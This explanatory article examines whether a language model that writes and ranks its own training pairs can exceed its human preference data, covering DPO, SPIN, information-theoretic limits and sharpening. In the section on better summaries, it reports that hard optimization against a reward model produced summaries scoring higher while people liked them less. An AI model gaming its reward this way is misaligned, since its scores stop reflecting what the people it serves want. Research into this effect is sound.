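# Whether a language model can exceed the quality of its human preference data when it generates and ranks its own training pairs

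## How a model trains on answers it writes and ranks itself

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. To shape its behaviour, developers have people write example answers or mark the better of two answers, then train the model to produce output closer to what those people wrote or preferred. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the price of one human comparison at a dollar or more, and that of a comparison by a language model at under a cent. Self-rewarding training reduces this cost by having the model write answers, score them itself, train on the result, and repeat the process. Researchers disagree about whether a model that learns this way can become better than the human data it started from.

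In one round of the method described in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), the model might receive the prompt "Why does bread go stale faster in the refrigerator?" It writes four answers, choosing words with some randomness so that the answers differ. The same model then scores each answer from 0 to 5, following instructions that award one point each for being relevant, covering a substantial part of the question, answering its basic elements usefully, being direct and well organized, and showing expert quality with nothing superfluous. Because scores vary between attempts, the model scores each answer three times and the procedure averages the results.

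Suppose the four answers to a prompt have average scores of 4.33, 3.67, 3.00 and 2.33. The top and bottom answers become a training pair, with the top one labelled as better, and the middle two are discarded. If all four tie, the prompt produces no pair. After a few thousand prompts, the developers train the model on the pairs, and the new version writes and scores the answers for the next round.

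No person reads any of the four answers, though the model had earlier learned from a few thousand human-written answers and human rankings. In their main experiments, Yuan and colleagues had a separate, fixed model write the prompts.

### Pretraining, demonstrations and preferences

A model has already learned a great deal before its first round of training on its own answers. In pretraining, the first stage, it learns to predict the next fragment of text across a huge body of books and web pages. The pretrained model can continue a text but responds poorly to questions, even when it has learned the answer. Lambert gives the example of the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. Asked to continue "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B,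 which has had further training, also names Bush, but then gives his dates in office and stops.

The model usually trains next on demonstrations, which are answers that people wrote for it to imitate. This training raises the probability of each answer word by word. The model then trains on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to one prompt, with a label from a person, called an annotator, marking which is better. Unlike a demonstration, a preference pair compares whole answers and includes an example of what to avoid. The better answer isn't necessarily good, since both may be wrong and the label records only that one is less wrong, clearer, or safer.

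Preference training is useful because a language model's training text includes bad examples as well as good ones. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the task as selecting the wanted behaviour from a very wide range of knowledge and ability, and gives two examples. Developers want a coding assistant to recognise common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but to write code like the rare skilled programmer in its training data. They also want a model to recognise a misconception that half the population holds without asserting it half the time.

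Annotators can't label every answer a model writes, so developers use other models to score answers. One option is a reward model, which learns from preference labels to give any answer a numerical score. Another is "LLM-as-a-judge", which means giving an ordinary language model scoring instructions in its prompt. Self-rewarding training uses LLM-as-a-judge, with the same model as both the generator, which writes the answers, and the judge, which scores them.

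### From preferences to a training rule

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model of preference. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score and that annotators' choices reflect those scores imperfectly. The probability that an annotator prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

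Here $x$ is the prompt, $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$, $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $e$ is the base of natural logarithms. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it.

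Developers train a reward model to give scores that make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. They do this by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the answer the annotator preferred (the winner) and $y_l$ is the other one (the loser).

The formula predicts that annotators will sometimes disagree. When two answers' scores differ by one point, about a quarter of the labels should favour the weaker answer, and a reward model with enough data can estimate the gap from that proportion. The model need not reproduce individual annotators' mistakes if these vary from person to person, but its scores will reflect any mistake that most annotators share.

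In the older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developers first train a reward model and then adjust the generator to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to drop the separate reward model. They started from a known result about the older recipe, namely that its ideal end product has an exact form:

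$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The term $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model, or reference model, gives to answer $y$, and $\pi^*(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the ideal trained model. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting, and $Z(x)$ rescales everything so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving this equation for $r$ expresses the score in terms of the two models' probabilities. Put that expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and $Z(x)$, which is hopelessly expensive to compute, cancels, because both answers share a prompt. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO), the quantity that training makes as small as it can:

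$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_D\Big[-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$. $D$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them. The ratio $\rho(y)$ is an answer's current probability divided by its probability at the start of training. At the start, this ratio is 1 for both answers, so the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.693. If training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the value that Yuan and colleagues used, the loss on that pair falls to about 0.626. Each training step raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, and has the largest effect on pairs that the model currently has in the wrong order. Rafailov and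 colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

The loss is the same whether an annotator or the model itself chose the preferred answer, so self-rewarding needs no new training method. The ideal trained model is the starting model with its probabilities reweighted by score. An answer that the starting model would almost never write therefore needs an enormous score to become common, and an answer with zero probability stays at zero.

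### Four ways to exceed the human data

People who argue about whether a model can "exceed" its human data often have different comparisons in mind. There are at least four:

- The model writes better answers than the human demonstrations. Checking this is simple in principle: show people both without saying which is which, and count.
- The model labels preference pairs more accurately than a single annotator does. A check needs ground truth, meaning correct labels from some independent source, or at least labels made with much more care.
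- The model does better than one trained directly on the same human labels. Here the fair test is between two models with the same starting point and the same human data, only one of which goes on to write and rank pairs of its own.
- The model judges better than the best people can. A panel of people can't settle this one by voting, because their votes are the thing in doubt.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, it might write better summaries than most internet users but judge summaries less well than a good editor does.

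### Better summaries than people wrote

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) showed that models could write better summaries than the human demonstrations they were trained on. The researchers used 123,169 Reddit posts, each with a short summary by the person who wrote the post. They first trained models to imitate those summaries. Then they paid annotators to make almost 65,000 comparisons between pairs of summaries, trained a reward model on the comparisons, and tuned the summarizing model to score well on it. This was RLHF with human labels throughout, and no model ranked its own work for training.

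Annotators then compared the models' summaries with the ones the posters had written. They preferred those of the feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters 61% of the time. They preferred those of an imitation-only model ten times that size 43% of the time, so it did worse than the people it imitated. A feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters did better still. Part of its advantage came from writing longer summaries than the posters did, but after a statistical correction for length, annotators still chose its summaries about 65% of the time. On a seven-point scale for overall quality, its summaries got the top score 45% of the time, against 23% for the human ones.

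The human-written Reddit summaries were not a very high standard to beat. They were written by unpaid posters summarizing their own stories, mostly about relationships, for a forum. When Stiennon and colleagues turned to news articles, they found that human-written references can be worse than they look. Their annotators rated the first three sentences of an article above the reference summary, by 6.23 to 5.54 on the seven-point scale. Those references were "highlights" from news sites, and many of the worst ones left out a key point or introduced information absent from the article. The team also had no comparison model trained on an equally expensive set of careful demonstrations, which it judged too costly to collect. The annotators who judged the Reddit summaries came from the same workforce whose preferences had trained the reward model, so "better" means better in those annotators'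 judgment.

Even so, we should expect this result. According to Lambert, a core intuition of the field is that people and models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Someone who can't write a good summary can often pick the better of two. Training a model to imitate demonstrations doesn't use that ability. Stiennon and colleagues point out that imitation pushes the model towards all the demonstrations, including the sloppy ones, and treats an invented fact much like an odd choice of synonym. Training on comparisons can favour the model's better answers over its worse ones, and some of those answers are better than any of the demonstrations.

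The gain had a limit. Stiennon and colleagues deliberately optimized increasingly hard against an earlier version of the reward model. Annotators liked the summaries more at first, but then their approval fell while the predicted scores kept improving. By the end, the reward model tended to give higher scores to summaries that people liked less. A reward model only approximates its annotators' preferences, and hard enough training leads to outputs for which the approximation is bad.

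Few people now dispute that a language model can write better answers than the people who wrote its training examples. Lambert reports that stronger models produce better training answers than most human writers can supply at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. There is less agreement that models can improve on human preference labels, which leading companies still treat as a competitive advantage.

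### How often annotators agree

Claiming that a model labels better than a single annotator requires knowing how well a single annotator labels. Accuracy is hard to measure without ground truth, so researchers mostly report agreement between annotators. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 experts, each with at least a master's degree, compare long research reports written by AI systems. Three experts labelled each of 5,651 pairs. Any two agreed 71.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Agreement was highest on law and regulation and lowest on the arts, so some of the disagreement presumably reflects taste. The team also made the comparisons hard on purpose by filtering out weak reports.

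Lv and colleagues call the 71.4% agreement rate a "practical upper bound" for any model trained on these labels. Their best model matched the experts' majority verdict 65.7% of the time, and they conclude that it had closed most of the gap. But the bound holds only if the experts are unanimous on the clear pairs and choose at random on the rest. If each expert instead independently picked the stronger report 83% of the time on every pair, two experts would agree on about 72% of pairs ($0.83^2 + 0.17^2$), close to the observed rate, but a model that always picked the stronger report would match any one expert 83% of the time. Because both situations produce about the same agreement rate, a rate of 71% among annotators doesn't by itself show that a model must stop at 71%.

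The summarization data from Stiennon and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Two annotators agreed 72% of the time on the training comparisons. Where there were enough labels to take the majority view of three annotators, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. The researchers themselves agreed with one another only 73% of the time on one set of pairs, but about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed.

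On one set of machine-written summaries the team also compared its larger reward model with its annotators directly:

| Judge | Agreement with a single annotator | Agreement with a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Another single annotator | 68.6% | 77.7% |
| The reward model | 70.8% | 78.0% |
| A group of three or more annotators | 74.4% | 84.4% |

The differences between the first two rows are within the margin of error, so in 2020 a model trained on human labels already predicted other people's choices about as well as one annotator did. A group of annotators still seemed to do better than either.

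People also disagree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test in which ten participants repeated comparisons after three days. They favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 cases, but in only 59% of the 29 cases where their first preference had been slight.

Some studies report higher agreement, but their figures need careful reading. *TaP* (2025), a study of automated preference data, reports nearly 80% agreement among human annotators on 300 pairs and over 90% among language models on the same task. The models may agree because they share errors. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy with little bias, while model labels are the reverse. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report an agreement statistic of 0.89 across 40,476 pairs, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They computed it after keeping only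 the three most similar labels for each pair and discarding pairs where even those three were far apart. This is a sensible way to clean a dataset, but it makes the statistic a poor guide to how often two annotators agree before filtering.

### Where the disagreement lies

The current dispute is about the other three comparisons: whether self-rewarding training can produce a model that labels more accurately than an annotator, that outperforms a model trained directly on the same human labels, or that judges better than the best people can. All sides argue over Yuan and colleagues' experiment, in which the model's judging seemed to improve along with its answers.

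One view is that the model can't exceed the quality of its human data, because training on its own judgments adds no new information about what makes an answer good. It can only repeat or amplify what its annotators taught it. A second view is that self-training adds no knowledge but still improves the model's answers, because the model learned far more in pretraining than its ordinary answers show, and ranking its own attempts brings that knowledge out. The third and most ambitious view is that the model also becomes a better judge with each round, so each version learns from better labels than the previous one did, and eventually from better labels than its annotators could have given.

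## The view that self-training cannot exceed the human data

A model learns nothing from anyone else while it ranks its own answers. Two mathematical results support the view that such a model can't exceed the quality of its human data. The first is a proof about self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which is similar to self-rewarding training except that the model's own answer is always treated as the worse one in the pair. The second is the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. It applies to any closed loop, meaning self-training in which the model's own outputs are the only information about the task added after training starts.

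### When the human answer always wins

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start from a model that already imitates demonstrations. In each round the model answers the prompts in the demonstration set, and each of its answers joins the demonstration for the same prompt to make a preference pair. The demonstration wins every time, so the method needs no annotator and no judge. Training uses the DPO loss, except that the reference model is now the model from the round before:

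$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(\lambda \log \rho_t(y) - \lambda \log \rho_t(y')\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,/\,\pi_t(y \mid x)$$

Here $y$ is the demonstration, drawn from the distribution of human answers $p_H$, and $y'$ is an answer from the current model $\pi_t$. The parameter $\lambda$ plays the same role as $\beta$ in DPO. The quantity inside the round brackets is the margin, $u$. It measures how far training has shifted probability from the model's answer towards the demonstration, and it is zero on every pair if the model doesn't change. Chen and colleagues prove that training can stop changing the model if and only if the model's distribution equals the human one.

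Suppose first that the two distributions are already equal. The demonstration and the model's answer are then two draws from the same source, so each pair is equally likely to occur with the roles reversed. Reversing the roles turns $u$ into $-u$, so a change to the model that gives $u = 1$ on one pair gives $u = -1$ on the reversed pair. The losses are 0.313 and 1.313, which average 0.813, whereas an unchanged model has a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.693, on both. The loss curve is convex, meaning that it bends upwards, so the average is at least $\log 2$ for every value of $u$, and no change to the model can reduce it further.

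Now suppose that the distributions differ, and consider the human distribution itself as a candidate for the next model. At $\lambda = 0$ its loss is $\log 2$, the same as for no change. As $\lambda$ rises from zero, its loss changes at the rate

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(p_H \,\|\, \pi_t) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_t \,\|\, p_H)\Big]$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. The rate is therefore negative, and for a small enough $\lambda$ the human distribution has a lower loss than the current model, so training can still reduce the loss.

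If each round finds the exact minimum, the next model is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_H(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Suppose people answer a certain question carefully 80% of the time and carelessly 20% of the time, while the model is careful only 20% of the time. With $\lambda = 2$, successive rounds raise the model's share of careful answers to 50%, 67% and 74%, approaching 80% without passing it. A model that began at 95% would fall to about 90% in the first round, because the careless human answers are part of SPIN's target.

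Chen and colleagues themselves write that a fixed target of human answers "inherently imposes a ceiling on the performance of fine-tuned LLM". They suggest that a target that changes during training could lift performance above that ceiling, possibly to a superhuman level.

The proof identifies a point at which training would stop, but it doesn't show that training reaches that point. It also assumes that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the human distribution exactly. If $\lambda$ is below one half, the exact update would overshoot the human distribution and leave the model further from it than before. The team used 0.1 for its first three rounds, and the runs presumably stayed stable because real training stops well short of the exact minimum.

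In the experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters went through four rounds of training on 50,000 prompts. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, while one more pass of plain imitation lowered it to 57.23. The gains shrank each round, from 2.66 points to 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19, as if the model were approaching a ceiling. Part of the slowdown came from changes to the training settings, since the team cut the peak learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds and raised $\lambda$ fiftyfold for the last one. The model could also still improve, as further training on about 62,000 preference pairs labelled by GPT-4 added another 0.89 points. The "human" answers came from OpenAI's models, which had written the dialogues in the dataset, so people hadn't directly set any ceiling the model was approaching.

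### When the model picks the winner

Self-rewarding training removes the fixed target, because its loss doesn't include the human distribution. The ideal update still multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, where $r$ is the judge's score. If a model answers carefully 80% of the time, $\beta$ is 1, and the judge scores careful answers one point higher than the rest, the careful share rises to 92% after one round and 97% after two. The updates stop changing the model only when all the answers it still writes have the same score, at which point Yuan and colleagues' procedure also has no pairs left to train on.

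A judge with the opposite preferences would lower the same model to 60% and then 35%. SPIN's ceiling therefore doesn't apply to self-ranked pairs, but neither does its guarantee of a sensible result, so the result depends on the judge.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) show in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that when a model is trained to imitate its own unselected answers, the best possible successor is an exact copy. They argue that if some other objective improves the successor, that objective should be analysed as part of the learning system. In self-rewarding training, the objective comes from the same model, which ranks its own answers. Defenders of the ceiling can fairly ask where the model's standard for ranking came from, if not from the human data, and how ranking could add to it.

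### Why a closed loop cannot gain information

The information argument makes that question precise. Let $X$ be anything the model might learn about, such as which of two drugs works better or which of two answers most people would prefer. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $Z$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. If $X$ is the answer to a yes-or-no question, with both answers equally likely, and $Z$ is a guess that is right nine times in ten, $I(X;Z)$ is 0.53 bits out of a possible 1.

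Two papers apply the data processing inequality to self-training. In *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026), each new model depends only on data that the previous model produced. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also allows the new model to start from the previous model's parameters, as it does in self-rewarding training.

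Let $Z_t$ be the model's parameters in round $t$, let $D_t$ be the preference pairs it writes and ranks, and let $W$ stand for the two together. The next model, $Z_{t+1}$, is the result of a computation on $W$ plus some random choices. The total information that $W$ and $Z_{t+1}$ jointly carry about $X$ is the same whichever we count first:

$$I(X;W) + I(X;Z_{t+1} \mid W) \;=\; I(X;Z_{t+1}) + I(X;W \mid Z_{t+1})$$

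A term such as $I(X;Z_{t+1} \mid W)$ means the extra information that $Z_{t+1}$ gives to someone who already knows $W$. That term is zero, because the new model comes entirely from $W$ and from randomness unrelated to $X$. The last term can't be negative. It follows that $I(X;Z_{t+1}) \le I(X;W)$. The pairs in $D_t$ likewise came from $Z_t$ and unrelated randomness, so $W$ holds no more information about $X$ than $Z_t$ does on its own. Chaining the rounds together gives

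$$I(X;Z_{t+1}) \;\le\; I(X;Z_t) \;\le\; \dots \;\le\; I(X;Z_0)$$

If a model has 0.53 bits of information about the answer to a yes-or-no question, it will still have at most 0.53 bits after generating a million answers, ranking them and training on them. Li and colleagues point out that random sampling adds candidates to choose from but no information about which are right.

The derivation rests on these assumptions:

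- Nothing related to $X$ enters after the start. This covers the prompts, the judge, any filter, and the decision when to stop. A developer who keeps the best of several rounds by checking them against known answers has let information in.
- The random choices in sampling and training are independent of $X$.
- $X$ is uncertain, so that there are probabilities to calculate with. A mathematical statement fails this test, since the axioms already settle whether it is true. Formally, the information about it is zero before training and zero afterwards, however much better the model becomes at proofs.
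- Information counts in full, whether or not anyone could extract it in a reasonable time.

Yuan and colleagues' main experiments depart slightly from the first assumption because a separate model wrote the prompts. SPIN violates the assumption because it reuses the demonstrations in every round, but the inequality still applies if we count the demonstrations among the starting inputs.

Li and colleagues go further and say that closed loops are predicted to decline. They describe training their judge model on its own earlier verdicts. The model inferred what the user wanted from each conversation and checked answers against that. Its acceptance rate fell in every round until it rejected nearly everything, although the answers under review stayed the same. They give no figures, and the inequality alone doesn't predict this result, because a loop that preserved all its information would also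 satisfy the inequality.

Losses need a separate cause, and Zenil and colleagues work one out for a simple case. They measure a model's diversity as the chance that two random answers differ. If the model's next distribution is the observed frequencies in $N$ samples from the current one, each round removes on average a fraction $1/N$ of that diversity. With 100 samples a round, about 37% is left after 100 rounds. The calculation assumes no ranking, so it describes drift rather than self-rewarding training. Wang and colleagues did see a decline in a real loop, where accuracy peaked at round 4 of 15 and then fell.

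### What the starting model already contains

The right-hand end of the chain is $I(X;Z_0)$, the information in the starting model. The limit therefore includes whatever that model learned from pretraining, demonstrations and preference labels. The labels alone would be the limit only for a model trained on nothing else.

A label on a given pair of answers carries at most one bit, so the almost 65,000 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected carry at most about 8 kilobytes. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per parameter. File size overstates how much a model has learned, and much of what it has learned is irrelevant to the task. Even so, the inequality does not prevent a model from using its pretraining to judge answers better than 8 kilobytes of labels could train it to.

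Defenders of this view can reply that pretraining text is also mostly human writing, so the model is still confined to human data. That is true, but the limit is then the pretraining text rather than the preference data. The pretraining text comes from millions of people, including specialists whom no annotation budget would cover. A model confined to what they all wrote might still label preference pairs more accurately than any of the project's annotators.

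*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves that any self-rewarding algorithm has a minimum failure rate in a single round, which depends on how confident and consistent the starting model is. When the model spreads its probability thinly over many answers, no self-rewarding algorithm can reliably improve it in one round. Such a model could remain worse than its demonstrations, but no fixed human target would keep a more confident model below them.

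### More accuracy from the same information

The inequality limits information, but people who ask whether a model has improved usually mean whether its answers have improved. For example, a model that gives the wrong answer to every yes-or-no question in some field has zero accuracy there, but its answers carry full information because anyone who knows about the pattern can reverse them. Training the model to flip its answers would raise its accuracy to 100% without adding any information. In a closed loop, though, the reason to flip them has to come from something else the model knows.

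Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove a less extreme version. They study points from two classes, scattered around two centres in a high-dimensional space. A classifier estimates each centre from labelled examples and assigns a new point to the nearer one. Processing the points beforehand could not improve a classifier based on the true distributions, as the inequality suggests. But when the centres are estimated from any finite number of labelled examples, some processing step makes the classifier more accurate. For ten examples per class and a moderate separation between the classes ($S = 4$ in their notation), their formula gives an error rate of about 30% in 1,000 dimensions. Compressing the points to 100 dimensions in the right way reduces it to about 10%. A classifier based on the true distributions has an error rate of about 2%.

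The compression removes irrelevant variation that the classifier had too few examples to learn to ignore, without adding any information about the classes. But it has to preserve the direction that separates the two classes, and Turgeman and Tirer's procedure for finding that direction uses extra unlabelled data. A model training itself in a closed loop would have to get the direction from what it has already learned.

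Zenil and colleagues, who are sceptics about self-improvement, nevertheless reject the inequality as an argument against any particular method. Their illustration is a list of $n$ positions, all holding a 0 except for a single 1. The full list fixes where the 1 is, so the information is all there from the start. A learner with time to check only the first $b$ positions has

$$\log_2 n - \frac{n-b}{n}\log_2(n-b)$$

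bits on average. For 1,024 positions, that is 0 bits before any checking, 5.5 bits after 512 checks, and the full 10 bits after all of them. The limit was 10 bits throughout. Computation brought the learner up to it, and two learners under the same limit can do very differently depending on how they search.

### Information that takes computation to reach

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, take this thought furthest. They argue that the usual measures of information assume an observer with unlimited computing power, and that for any real observer, computation can create information. To make this exact, they look for the program that gives the shortest total description of some data $D$ while running within a time limit $T$:

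$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \Big\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(D)}\big] \Big\}, \qquad S_T(D) = |P^*|$$

The set $\mathcal{P}_T$ contains the programs that run within the time limit, and $|P|$ is a program's length in bits. The second term is the number of bits still needed to record the data given the program's predictions. The length of the program that minimizes the total, $S_T(D)$, is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with the same time limit can learn from it. The rest looks random to that observer. For a neural network, a rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between the training loss curve and its final level, since a long, steady fall in the loss means the network kept learning structure.

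Their simplest example is a row of 64 cells, each on or off. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues applied a rule 48 times to random starting rows and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. They compared three rules, each of which fits in a line of code:

| Rule | What the pattern does | What the model learned |
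|---|---|---|
| 15 | Repeats in a regular way | Quickly learned all there was, so low epiplexity |
| 30 | Looks chaotic | Almost nothing, so low epiplexity and high apparent randomness |
| 54 | Forms complex but partly predictable structures | Kept improving with more training, so high epiplexity |

By the standard measures, the final rows contain no information beyond the starting row and a very short rule. An observer with unlimited computing power would just run the rule. A model that can't run all 48 steps has to learn shortcuts instead, such as which shapes travel along the row and what happens when they collide. In another experiment, with rule 54, models that could work through the intermediate steps overtook the others once they had enough computing power. The estimated epiplexity then dropped abruptly, apparently because those models had switched to simulating the rule.

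If this carries over to language models, a model could learn from its own outputs. It would work out the consequences of what it knows and train on them, after which it could use them without working them out again. This would make the model better without adding any information in the mathematical sense.

The same group also answers the SPIN form of the argument, which holds that a model can at most match the human distribution. They point out that predicting text can require abilities that producing it did not. The author of a murder mystery may choose the culprit first and plant the clues afterwards, but a reader who wants to predict the culprit's name has to solve the crime. A model that matched human answers perfectly might therefore contain abilities that the people who wrote them never used. Its answers would still be no better than theirs on average, so this reply doesn't refute SPIN's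 limit on output, but further training might be able to draw on those abilities.

Those who hold that self-training cannot exceed the human data have two good replies to the broader argument. First, a correct program computed every final row in the cell experiment, whereas a self-training language model has to compute its own training data, which will include its mistakes as well as its discoveries. Second, epiplexity doesn't distinguish between useful and useless structure, and Finzi and colleagues state that a model can learn a great deal that is irrelevant to a given task.

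The game-playing system AlphaZero learned superhuman chess without any human games. But the rules of chess determined who won each game, and Zenil and colleagues count those rules as a check from outside the model. Self-rewarding training has no such check, because the model judges its own outputs.

Computation also can't settle every kind of question. With enough time, a model could work out the final row of cells from the first, or find a shorter proof, because the answers follow from information it already has. People's preferences often don't follow from anything the model knows. For example, it can't work out by reasoning alone whether the readers of a particular newspaper like their summaries dry or chatty.

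### The claim that survives

Several of these results rule out unlimited improvement, but they don't show that improvement stops at the quality of the human data. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly distinguishes systems that improve themselves repeatedly from systems that do so without bound. A self-training model may surpass its demonstrations, or its annotators, long before it reaches any limit.

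The claim holds up only as a claim about information. A closed loop can't learn anything about the world, or about what people want, that can't be inferred from its starting model and other inputs. If nothing in a model's training indicates whether patients prefer to hear a bad prognosis bluntly or gradually, the model can't find out by ranking its own answers, though it may well settle on one approach and grow more confident in it. What the model had learned before the loop began sets the limit. That limit matches the quality of the human answers only when training makes those answers the fixed target, as SPIN does.

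## The view that self-training brings out what the model already knows

According to the information argument, a model in a closed loop cannot go beyond what it had learned before the loop began. Supporters of a second view accept that limit but argue that a model's ordinary answers fall far short of it. They hold that pretraining supplies nearly all of the knowledge, and that human labels mostly indicate which part of it people want. If so, self-training can make a model better than its labels without adding to what it knew after pretraining.

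Suppose annotators favour the accurate answer in a few hundred preference pairs about medicine. They may know little medicine themselves, but the model was pretrained on medical textbooks. If training on the pairs leads the model to favour accuracy in general, it can apply that standard to answers that none of the annotators could have graded.

### Labels as a pointer

*LIMA* (2023) named this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a model gains almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style of answer to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for the later training, so *LIMA* used only 1,000 prompts with answers, varied in subject but uniform in style.

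*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) makes the idea precise by defining a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. The hypothesis is then that access to a pretrained model makes that program much shorter. For mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, programs of a few kilobytes were enough to get strong performance out of pretrained models. The almost 65,000 comparisons in Stiennon and colleagues' summarization data carry about that much information. A set of labels far too small to teach a model a subject could therefore still be large enough to bring out what the model already knows about it.

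The pointer isn't always that short. In the same experiments, a model that had only been pretrained often needed programs of megabytes or even gigabytes to score highly, and further training cut this to less than a kilobyte. *Represented but misread* (2026) also notes, in its review of the evidence, that the gains from later training keep growing with the amount of data. This counts against the view that a thousand examples are enough, though more data might just make the pointer more exact.

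### Sharpening

If the knowledge is already there, self-training needs some way to reach it without help. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, propose that it works by sharpening, which means moving probability onto answers that the model already rates highly. The rating can be any score that comes from the model alone, including its verdict when a prompt asks it to grade an answer. For their theorems they use the simplest candidate, the logarithm of the probability that the starting model gives to the answer:

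$$r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$$

Rewarding a model for writing what it was already likely to write need not be circular, because its most likely answer may still be one that it rarely writes, and that answer can be hard to find. Computing the probability of a given answer is quick, but finding the most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no known method is fast on every instance.

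The usual shortcut for finding the most likely answer is greedy decoding, where the model picks the most likely next word at every step. Suppose one answer beginning "No" has a probability of 40%, and three answers beginning "Yes" have 20% each. Greedy decoding starts with "Yes", because those three answers total 60%, so it misses the "No" answer, which is the most likely one. Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding always finds the most likely answer if that answer has more than half of the probability.

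Their definition of success follows from this. Let $y^*(x)$ be the starting model's likeliest answer to prompt $x$. A new model $\hat\pi$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-sharpened if

$$\Pr_x\big[\hat\pi(y^*(x) \mid x) \ge 1-\delta\big] \ge 1-\epsilon$$

With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, for example, the new model must give at least 90% of its probability to the starting model's most likely answer on at least 95% of prompts. The starting model's parameters already determine that answer, so training only saves the work of searching for it, and the data processing inequality still holds.

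The definition doesn't require the model's highest-rated answer to be good. Huang and colleagues treat its quality as an empirical question, and their theorems cover only how much sampling it takes to find that answer and train the model to give it.

### Coverage

A method that learns from samples can't reinforce an answer that never comes up. The amount of probability that the starting model gives to the answers worth finding is its coverage, which Huang and colleagues measure with the coefficient

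$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

A lower coefficient is better. If the favourite answer always has a probability of 40%, the coefficient is 2.5. A few hard prompts can dominate the average. For example, if the favourite answer has a probability of 50% on nine prompts and 1 in 10,000 on a tenth, the coefficient is about 1,000.

In the worst case, any method that only samples answers and looks up their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to $C_{\text{cov}}/\epsilon^2$. Huang and colleagues compare several methods with this limit.

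The supervised variant samples many answers to each prompt, keeps the most likely one, and trains the model to imitate it. For a fixed $\delta$, the number of samples this needs matches the lower limit apart from logarithmic factors, so no method of the same kind can do much better on the hardest problems. Doubling the coverage coefficient doubles the number of samples, and halving the share of prompts on which sharpening may fail quadruples it. In a version that draws more samples for some prompts than for others, halving that share only doubles the number.

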